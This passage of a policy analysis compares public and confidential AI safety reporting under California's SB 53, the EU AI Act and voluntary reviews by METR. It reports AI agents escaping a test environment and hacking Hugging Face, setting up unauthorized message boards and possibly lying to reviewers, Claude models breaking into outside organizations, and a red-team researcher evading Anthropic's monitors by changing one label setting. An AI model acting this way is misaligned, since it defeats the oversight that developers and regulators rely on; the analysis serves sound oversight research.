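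Publication may have made this worse, because a low number of disengagements was good advertising. It also gave companies a reason to discourage test drivers from taking over when they felt unsure, which would have been more dangerous than a misleading ranking. But the state never collected these reports confidentially, so there is no comparison to draw on. As with factories' estimates of their own emissions, the published numbers could improve without the cars becoming safer.

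The companies reported more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV. The department then dropped disengagement reports because it thought they revealed little about safety. Its new rules, adopted on April 28, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*), require companies to report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies must also report hard braking, immobilized vehicles, more types of collision and miles traveled, according to Automotive Fleet.

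Companies still have to judge whether a malfunction caused a takeover, so they could influence that number too. They have less discretion over hard braking, which a car can measure automatically if the rule sets a clear threshold. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when they see an automated vehicle apparently break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours (Inside Global Tech). The DMV can compare these notices, which the company did not write, with the company's reports.

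## What frontier AI laws require, and who may read it

California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to publish some safety documents on their websites and send others to state officials in confidence. This divides public from confidential information more evenly than NHTSA's crash reporting does, since most of what automated-vehicle companies tell NHTSA about their crashes is public.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

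Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only a few ways this could happen, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

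### Four documents

| Document | Who must produce it | Where it goes | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Company website | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Yes, with redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | Company website | By the time the model is deployed | Yes, with redactions |
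| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | No |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

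The framework explains how a company decides whether a model could be dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it responds to incidents. The transparency report comes out with each new model. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law sets no standard for how good the assessments must be. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called this "a very light-touch approach".

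Companies may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the complete text for five years. But SB 53 does not require them to send the complete text to the state, so California's officials may see no more of a redacted transparency report than the public does unless they investigate. NHTSA, by contrast, could still read a crash narrative that Tesla had redacted.

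The internal-use summary covers models that a company uses itself, for example to write software or run AI experiments. The company sends it to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters and must restrict the summary to staff with a specific need to know. The company chooses how much of its assessment to include in the summary. It also largely decides what to assess, because the law requires a summary of "any assessment" and leaves the method to the company's own framework. A company could therefore investigate less so that it has less to report, even though nobody publishes the summary.

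An incident report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use. OES may pass it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. In early 2026 OES had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving developers interim contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

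Both confidential documents are exempt from California's Public Records Act. The state can withhold them without proving that release would do harm, which the NRC had to prove before 1992. SB 53 also lets OES accept incident reporting under a federal scheme instead, if that scheme is substantially equivalent or stricter. A report might then go only to a federal agency, and its secrecy would depend on federal rules such as FOIA's Exemption 4.

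### Misleading statements and a small fine

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban appears to cover the confidential summaries too, because it is not limited to published documents. It does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

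Suppose a developer tests a model it uses internally and finds that the model switched off its own monitoring in 4 of 500 runs. If the developer writes in the summary that this never happened, it has almost certainly broken the law. If it mentions "occasional unexpected behavior", the Attorney General would have to argue that this vague wording was materially misleading. If an engineer reasonably but wrongly blamed the four runs on a software bug, the exception protects the developer.

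This protection probably encourages candor. Without it, a cautious lawyer would have reason to delete every tentative explanation, and the NRC valued such explanations most in INPO's nuclear reports.

The fine is a bigger weakness. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, whether it withholds a document, misleads, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. It does not apply to smaller frontier developers, which must also report incidents.

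The maximum fine of $1 million is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company that can receive it, since annual revenue of $500 million is about $1.4 million a day. This fine is F in the reporting rule, R + P ≤ qF. If q, the chance of detection, is one in four, the expected fine for one violation is $250,000. A developer could easily lose more than that if a bad finding delayed a major release by a week. The fine alone therefore gives the developer little reason to report such a finding, publicly or privately, though fines for several violations would add up and exposure could also damage its reputation.

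Employees are probably the people most likely to reveal that a confidential summary left something out. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for reporting to the Attorney General what they reasonably believe is a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting. Contractors who might know of an omission do not have these protections, because the legislature removed them from the bill.

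Employees can sue over retaliation, but members of the public cannot sue a developer merely for breaking SB 53, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). This limit on lawsuits should keep P, the cost of publicity, somewhat lower than it was for companies whose SEC letters helped shareholders' lawyers. A lawyer could still quote a developer's transparency report in a case under another law.

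From January 1, 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Denmark releases similar statistics on aviation, but its authority received thousands of reports a year from many pilots and controllers, whereas far fewer companies train models above California's threshold. Readers may therefore guess which company was involved in an incident unless OES removes so much detail that they may learn very little from the report.

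### Why internal-use assessments became confidential

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish risk assessments for the models they used internally. By September 11, 2025, when the Assembly committee reconsidered the bill, amendments had removed that requirement. Developers would instead send confidential summaries of the assessments to OES.

The committee's analysis lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. Anthropic, one of the developers it would regulate, supported it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New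 York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

The Act gives a different reason for limiting public access to the reports, which is that they may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". California's constitution requires legislators to justify any limit on public access to government records, and their justification here does not mention candor.

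Public safety is a good reason to keep an incident report confidential until the developer has fixed the weakness it describes. But the exemption has no time limit, so it also covers a three-year-old assessment of a model the company has stopped using, for which the safety reason is weaker. Legislators could instead have let developers remove dangerous details from internal-use assessments and publish the rest, as they did for transparency reports.

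The legislature did not find that publication would make companies' assessments less frank, so the amendment is not evidence that it would have. Some of the companies that lobbied for the amendment may still have feared this effect.

### An attack below the reporting threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California's SB 53 did not require anyone to report the attack. The state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

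The definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain this. Losing control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that risk must involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. According to the committee's analysis, amendments had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that caused harm.

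OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack anyway, but it would have struggled to stay silent. Hugging Face had revealed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had broken into three outside organizations is better evidence that developers sometimes publish bad news when no law requires it, although those organizations might have discovered the break-ins themselves.

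OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53 by having developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face. The state would learn more about such attacks from this monitoring than from any change in who can read the reports, because a developer can currently be completely candid in its mandatory submissions without mentioning one.

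### Auditors in Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws whose definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms are nearly identical to California's, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to reading confidential reports from companies. That experience may help the new office ask better questions than a disaster-response office would, though bank examiners have far more power to check a company's answers on site.

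The Illinois law, SB 315, adds an independent auditor as a new reader. Large developers must have one check their compliance every year, beginning in 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. An auditor who can see internal test results could compare them with what the company told the public and the state. In the reporting model, this raises q without raising P, because the auditor can catch an omission without publishing the secret. The size of the increase will depend on what the auditor may see and whether the company can replace an auditor who asks difficult questions.

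California has regulated AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Two laws that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 set up a register of auditors and a voluntary class of state-approved verifiers. From 2029, auditors who check compliance with state law must register. They may not review their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An audit may help a company defend itself against a lawsuit over harm from its AI. Developers with good results have the most to gain from a voluntary audit. If they get one, people may suspect that unaudited developers have worse results, which might eventually push those developers to get audited too.

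Some of these state rules could face a legal challenge or give way to federal policy, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). For now, American and foreign rules seem to be converging on published safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The rules still differ on who should read the evidence behind those frameworks.

### Model Reports in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, a category that includes the catastrophic dangers covered by SB 53. Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. Companies that sign it send a Model Report on each of these models to the European Commission's AI Office. In the report, they describe their risk assessments and safeguards and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

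Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of what it receives, including trade secrets. The Code asks companies to publish a summary of a Model Report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets them remove sensitive passages. The European public may therefore get nothing, even though the European regulator gets a fuller document than California's does.

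A developer that sells the same model in the EU and California may describe its risks in a confidential Model Report for Brussels and a public transparency report for California. The AI Office could compare the two kinds of report, as Turner and his colleagues did for drug trials, and publish only the totals. For example, it could count the unfavourable test results in the Model Reports and how many of them also appear in the public reports. Some gaps would not indicate less candour, because the two laws require different information and California requires only a summary.

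Even this would not show how frank the Model Reports are, because a company could leave the same bad result out of both documents. However, under the Act the Commission may demand more information from a developer, whether or not it signed the Code, and fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. It has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. They can rise with a company's worldwide turnover, so F can be far larger than under SB 53.

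A precise question also makes it easier to prove that an answer is incomplete. If the Commission asks for every test in which a model tried to copy itself to another computer, an answer that omits one is clearly incomplete. But the Commission has to know enough to ask, as Coglianese and colleagues warned.

Members of the public might try to obtain Model Reports under the EU's access-to-documents law, which covers documents the Commission receives as well as those it writes. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an inspection, investigation or audit, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if release would undermine public security, with no public-interest exception. If only part of a document needs protection, the Commission should release the rest.

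The Commission would have a strong argument for withholding details that might help someone misuse a model. It might also argue that developers would tell the AI Office less if they expected publication, and that this would undermine its investigations. This second argument would closely resemble the NRC's about INPO's reports, and a court could ask for the same kinds of evidence that Edwards wanted. European regulators have already released clinical study reports that drug companies had to submit, so a developer cannot be sure that its Model Report will stay secret, and a cautious one may already be writing with publication in mind.

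### What outside readers can check

The most influential argument for publication in California came from a group of experts that Newsom convened after vetoing a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach and favoured "public-facing transparency requirements to best advance accountability" (quoted in Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). Legislators drew on the report when they wrote SB 53, and added a finding that some developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent and insufficient.

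This argument depends on how much outside readers raise q in the reporting model. They can raise it a lot for a released AI model. If a transparency report claims that the model refuses nearly all requests for help with dangerous chemistry, researchers anywhere can send it such requests and count the refusals, so a developer that exaggerates runs a real risk of embarrassment.

Outsiders have no such access to a model that a company uses only internally. If the company reports that the model never tried to evade its monitoring, readers can check the report against other documents but cannot repeat the test. Publishing the report therefore adds little to q, while P may be high, since the report could alarm the public or show competitors how far the company has got. This supports roughly the division that California adopted, though legislators did not choose it for this reason.

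Publication could still be useful even where it does little to make firms more candid. OES could overlook an important warning in the internal-use summaries, as EPA did with DuPont's GenX notices, and no outside reader could point it out because the summaries are secret.

### Publishing redacted summaries

California could publish the internal-use summaries with sensitive passages removed, while OES kept the complete versions. NHTSA handles crash reports similarly. Redaction would address the public safety risk that legislators cited, but the effect on candor is harder to predict.

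One argument in favour is that developers have little incentive to mislead the state in these summaries, which is plausible while the summaries remain secret. SB 53 gives OES no power to stop a company from using a model, so R, the regulatory cost of reporting bad news, is low, and P is close to zero. If R is $100,000, the chance of detection is one in four and the fine is the maximum $1 million, the expected penalty for concealment is $250,000, so the company is better off reporting.

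If publication adds a publicity cost (P) of $500,000, reporting costs the company $600,000 in total, and it does better by keeping quiet. Outside readers would have to raise the chance of detection to 60% to restore its incentive to report, which seems unlikely for a model they cannot use. Redaction would help only if P came mainly from trade secrets or security, because SB 53 does not allow companies to redact information to avoid embarrassment.

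Under the $10 million maximum fine that legislators removed from the bill, the original one-in-four chance of detection would make the expected penalty $2.5 million, and the company would report under either system. The figures for R, P and q are invented, but they show why the case for publishing these summaries depends on the fine. A company with little incentive to mislead in a secret document may still have a strong one if the document is public.

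California is unusually well placed to find out how publication would change what companies report. Developers have had to send OES confidential summaries of their assessments since 2026. If legislators made new summaries public from a set date, OES could compare them with the same companies' earlier ones. It could count the specific test results and failures in each, and note where boilerplate had replaced them. The comparison would be less useful for detecting changes in the assessments themselves, because a company that had stopped running a test would have no result to summarise.

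### Promises that are hard to break

SB 53 also gives lawyers a reason to make the published frameworks vaguer, because a developer can be fined for breaking promises that it wrote itself. For example, a company that has only one outside laboratory test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons would break a promise to use two laboratories, but not a promise of "appropriate external testing."

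Bailey (2026) takes a more favourable view in *Regulating the Frontier*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. It does so for commitments they have already made and would be embarrassed to drop. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This makes dropping a commitment conspicuous, but it does less to encourage developers to make new ones.

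If frameworks became vaguer under SB 53, the main cause would be the legal penalty, not publicity. The leading developers published frameworks voluntarily before 2026, so readers could already hold them to their promises. SB 53 mainly added the penalty, which would encourage vague promises even if only the Attorney General could read the frameworks. Researchers who compared the voluntary frameworks with the mandatory ones would therefore be measuring the effect of liability, not of publication.

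*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discusses how much detail the state should expect, among other questions. Scott Singer was its lead writer. The guide describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, with companies disclosing what they know and government bodies checking it. It recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate AI systems and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One writer has since moved to Anthropic, another to OES, and an adviser to OpenAI, all of which have a stake in how much detail the state expects.

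Their emphasis on checking fits the reporting model better than an argument over secrecy alone does. More capable officials would raise q for both confidential and public documents, and would be more likely to notice when a reassuring summary contains no results.

### The November 2026 proposals

The Attorney General does not appear to have brought a public case under SB 53 by late November 2026, so nobody yet knows how a court would apply the ban on misleading statements. Proposals in Congress for mandatory audits and incident reporting had not become law either, according to Tam.

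On November 18 Newsom released recommendations for a much stronger system, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input.

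Baseline standards would make vague frameworks less useful to a company, because it could no longer choose every promise it had to keep. Independent testing would raise q, including for models that outsiders cannot use. But the power to shut down or limit a model would also raise R, perhaps enormously. At present, a developer can tell OES that an internal model has begun to design its successor and expect few direct consequences under SB 53. Under the proposals, the same disclosure might lead the state to stop the work. Developers would then have a reason to be less candid even in completely confidential reports, and a $1 million fine would do almost nothing to change that.

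## What reviewers with access to unpublished AI evidence have found

California's confidential summaries of internal AI use are too new and too secret for outsiders to compare with what developers publish. But a few outsiders have read frontier developers' unpublished material and reported publicly on it. Most of them work for METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior.

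The reviewers' reports are the closest thing to a direct test of how candid frontier developers are, but no law required any company to give METR access, and a developer that expected an embarrassing result could decline. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, though companies have given it free access to their models.

### Four companies, one report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined the AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they used them. The companies also answered METR's detailed questionnaire. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the answers included information missing from the companies' public documents.

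METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it going against a serious effort to shut it down. METR said the breadth of its analysis and its access let it reach this conclusion without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

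The four companies let METR publish the report without their approval. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the published version leaves out some supporting context and does not mark each omission. Readers therefore cannot tell how much is missing or which company it concerns.

Companies also told METR privately about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved, even though they could not veto the report. This is evidence against the strongest form of the claim that publication makes firms less candid. The evidence is limited because the companies may have trusted METR to leave out sensitive details. Appearing alongside three rivals also makes bad news less damaging to each company, since readers may see it as the whole industry's problem. And METR could not count the incidents that companies did not disclose.

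METR set out to measure risk rather than grade the companies' honesty, and its summary of the findings does not count the bad results that each company gave METR but left out of its own publications. METR could make that comparison, as Turner and his colleagues did for antidepressants, if each company gave METR a complete list of the safety tests it had run on a model.

### Flaws that Anthropic did not know about

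As part of the same project, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 playing the part of a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and an agent could remove that label by changing a single setting. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Another bug left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of METR finding it.

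METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so it thought the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat.

The flaws are the clearest example of a reviewer finding something missing from a developer's account. Their omission is not evidence that Anthropic lacked candor, because Anthropic did not know about them. Outside readers could not have found them either, because they had no access to the monitoring software. The regulator would have learned more by sending in a tester than by changing who could read Anthropic's reports.

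Anthropic also let METR, an outside reviewer, look for problems in part of its monitoring system and publish what it found, which is the opposite of holding back for fear of publication. But this was a single three-week visit, so it does not show that Anthropic would allow the same scrutiny everywhere, or that other developers would allow it at all.

A company can also report an incident late because it noticed it late. When Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during testing, it said the break-ins had at first gone undetected. As with Tesla's late crash reports, the delay alone does not show that the company was reluctant to report.

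### Reading the redacted passages

METR has also reviewed risk reports written by Anthropic, which allows a closer comparison between public and private evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, for which Anthropic provided additional unpublished material. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also drew on an earlier review, for which it had read five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version, seen a draft of an internal review, and received answers from Anthropic to more than two dozen questions.

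Readers of a redacted document cannot tell whether a missing passage contains a trade secret or a bad test result, but a reviewer who has read the passage can say whether it changes the conclusion without revealing what it contains. METR tries to mark where unpublished evidence influenced its judgment, so readers know which conclusions they cannot check for themselves.

This still does not show how publication affects what Anthropic writes. Anthropic may have written the five passages frankly because it expected to redact them, or it may have written them as it would have for the public. To find out, METR would need to compare them with passages on similar subjects that Anthropic had expected to publish.

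### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate how the agents behaved. The three investigators published their findings on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

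OpenAI chose the dates the reviewers would cover, June 26 to July 13. The reviewers did not examine earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation or its plans to fix the problems. A report with such limits can be accurate about the period it covers and still leave out the most embarrassing events before or after it.

Within those dates, the reviewers' access improved as they asked for more. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice. They began with about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted that the earlier set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records on the last visit, including some they already had. They also interviewed nine researchers. But they could not question the main model involved,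 which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems directly.

The reviewers could partly check whether OpenAI had left anything out. They took a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and searched their records for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their records had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is much better than relying on OpenAI's assurance that the records were complete, although the messages also came from OpenAI.

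Even so, there were more than a thousand very long records, too many for three people to read in six days. The reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It sometimes missed data and described other agents' conduct too charitably, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had lied to them. A regulator that receives complete records from a developer may also need AI to read them, and so could have the same difficulty.

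### What OpenAI could remove

The reviewers had much less control over this report than METR had over the Frontier Risk Report. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that was not already public. OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, whereas their private report to the company contained more than 100. It also removed some figures and some details of how it had trained and used the main model, to protect its intellectual property.

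The reviewers state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions "except where explicitly noted". That assurance covers only the unmarked redactions. The marked ones include the missing training details, which might help to explain why the agents behaved as they did.

The report does include some information that reflects badly on OpenAI. Several OpenAI researchers told the reviewers that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. One also suggested that the agents had cooperated so readily because training had taught them to work together in certain cases. The NRC feared losing this kind of tentative explanation if INPO's reports became public. Here, the researcher gave it to reviewers who were writing a public report, and OpenAI left it in.

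That is encouraging, but OpenAI's staff may have spoken freely partly because they knew the company could redact a damaging remark before publication. OpenAI had also described some of the earlier incidents at a security conference, so leaving in the remark about message boards may have carried less risk.

The reviewers did not compare their findings with OpenAI's own report on the attack. They had not seen it before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI had also used their investigation in writing its report, so any agreement between the two is weak evidence that OpenAI's account was complete.

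### Reviewers who need to be invited back

The review contains better evidence that the reviewers were cautious than that OpenAI was. In a footnote, METR explains that the reviewers knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. Apart from OpenAI's redactions, the reviewers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company.

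The reviewers, to their credit, disclosed this pressure, and they say they stand by their conclusions. But the pressure shows how publication can make a report less frank even if the company tells the reviewers everything. A public review puts the company's reputation at some risk, and reviewers who depend on such invitations have a reason to reduce that risk by softening the report.

A legal duty to admit reviewers would make them less dependent on the company's goodwill, but it might also make the company's staff less helpful. The reviewers described OpenAI as "very forthcoming", and OpenAI might have answered a compulsory inspector's questions more narrowly. Nobody has compared a voluntary and a compulsory review of the same developer, so either effect could be larger.

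### How much reviewers should publish

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment and describe four ways to handle the results.

| What evaluators publish | What the public learns | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that the assessment took place | No public pressure to fix problems |
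| A statement | The developer, the purpose and the dates | Readers may wrongly assume that the developer did well |
| A summary | The scope, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Readers cannot check the evidence |
| A detailed report | The methods, supporting evidence and open questions as well | Greater risk of revealing secrets, so developers may be less willing to take part |

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Developers would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but evaluators would control the text and state whether any redaction matters to their conclusions. Developers would publish which recommendations they accept and explain why they reject the others.

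The scope of the right to redact will depend on its wording. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting developers remove information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to someone else or important for security, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. A developer could still describe many unfavourable findings as commercially sensitive. OpenAI, for example, might have been allowed to remove the same training details under this rule. The evaluators' statement about whether a redaction matters is therefore an important safeguard, but its reliability depends on their independence.

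Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings after seeing them. This would bring P, the cost of publicity in the reporting model, close to zero for the worst results, and so might persuade more developers to take part. But if developers still had to disclose each assessment's purpose and dates, readers would notice any missing findings, and unravelling could eventually push even developers with poor results to publish. This would not happen if developers could also keep the assessment secret.

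*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving different readers different versions of an audit report. The public would get a summary or redacted version, while the company's executives and board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. This resembles how NHTSA handles crash reports, except that an auditor, rather than the company, would write the report.

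Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, which depend partly on how far an auditor has to trust the company. Level 1 is the best current practice. At level 2, auditors would see more unpublished information and rely less on the company's statements. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. By this standard, today's reviewers can find some omissions but cannot certify that a developer has been candid.

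### The warning about self-censorship

In an earlier paper, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) considered how an outside reviewer might check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They warned that giving detailed results to bodies close to regulators might create "chilling effects, potentially leading to company self-censorship".

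Homewood and colleagues offer no evidence for this sentence. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite research on why employees hide things from reviewers, including that they fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, believe speaking up will change nothing, and want to protect their pay. One study found that people may act dishonestly as a group when they share the reward. These are good reasons to expect silence from an engineer whose shares will rise if the company releases a new model. But they concern employees, and most of them would apply even if nobody outside the company read the review.

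Their legal argument applies more directly to companies. If a review shows that a developer knew about a danger and did not respond properly, someone harmed by its product could use the review to argue that the developer was negligent. Charnock and colleagues cite a related case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer's lawyers would therefore have good reason to worry about what a reviewer writes down. The case does not show that the order made companies less candid, and it involved a lawsuit rather than a report to a regulator.

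Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that while assessments remain voluntary, developers that take part expose themselves to risks that others avoid, so fewer may take part, or those that do may allow less access. They also think developers may be more reluctant if evaluators can report serious concerns to a government body. Sophie Williams worked on both this paper and the earlier one, so the two warnings are not fully independent.

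According to some of the research cited by Homewood and colleagues, however, employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior management. A reviewer can therefore learn things that would not appear in a report written by management.

A developer could test the warning by letting METR assess ten internal projects and, before any interviews, choose five at random for public reports. Staff would know whether their project's report would be published. If publication made them less candid, METR should find fewer admitted failures and more unanswered questions in the five public assessments than in the other five. Ten projects would be a small sample, but the results would still be better evidence than another prediction.

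The few existing reviews cannot yet settle the question. One organization carried out most of them, on different subjects and under different publication terms, at companies that had agreed to take part. A developer that considered a review and declined would not appear in these reports, even though its decision would be the best example of the chilling effect both papers predict.

### Changes that developers did not announce

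Researchers can study developers' published safety frameworks without an invitation. Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected every public version he could find of 12 developers' frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared each new version with the previous one and checked whether the company, in its own account of the revision, told readers what had changed.

Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. xAI made four of the revisions and published no account of its changes. The other eight contained 392 material changes.

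The companies clearly announced 140 of these changes. For another 134, they mentioned the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. They did not mention the remaining 118. By Zhu's strict standard, which counts both of the last two groups, companies failed to identify 252 of the 392 changes, or 64%. By his lenient standard, which counts only the 118 unmentioned changes, the figure is 30%.

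| Direction of change | Material changes | Clearly announced | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 57 | 130 (70%) |
| Commitment strengthened | 54 | 26 | 28 (52%) |
| Commitment added | 151 | 57 | 94 (62%) |

Companies were less likely to announce a change that weakened a commitment than one that strengthened it, and this held in seven of the eight revisions. In one case, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version referred only to "historical rates", but the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

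Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide these changes. The people who write an announcement may just describe the parts they are proudest of. This is still selective disclosure, much like drug companies' press releases about the FDA's refusal letters. But unlike the drug companies, the developers published the complete new text, so anyone with both versions could find the changes. The discipline claim depends on someone making that comparison, and Zhu had to get 14 of his files from the Internet Archive.

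The percentages are less certain than the counts make them look. Zhu classified the changes with help from Claude models, which are made by Anthropic, one of the companies he studied. No other person classified them independently. When two other Claude models classified a sample, they often disagreed with him about whether a company had announced a change clearly or only in part. Their strict rates for that sample were 52% and 55%, against his 58%, so the main finding does not depend on a single classifier. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the overall strict rate from 64% to 49%.

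SB 53's fines for broken promises might encourage companies to make their frameworks vaguer, and Zhu's data also allow an early check of this. Among changes to existing commitments, 78% weakened them in revisions before the law took effect in January 2026, compared with 72% in later revisions. The share that companies failed to announce clearly rose from 60% to 67%. There are too few revisions to attribute either difference to the law, but there is no sign that it sped up the weakening of commitments or made companies describe their changes more fully.

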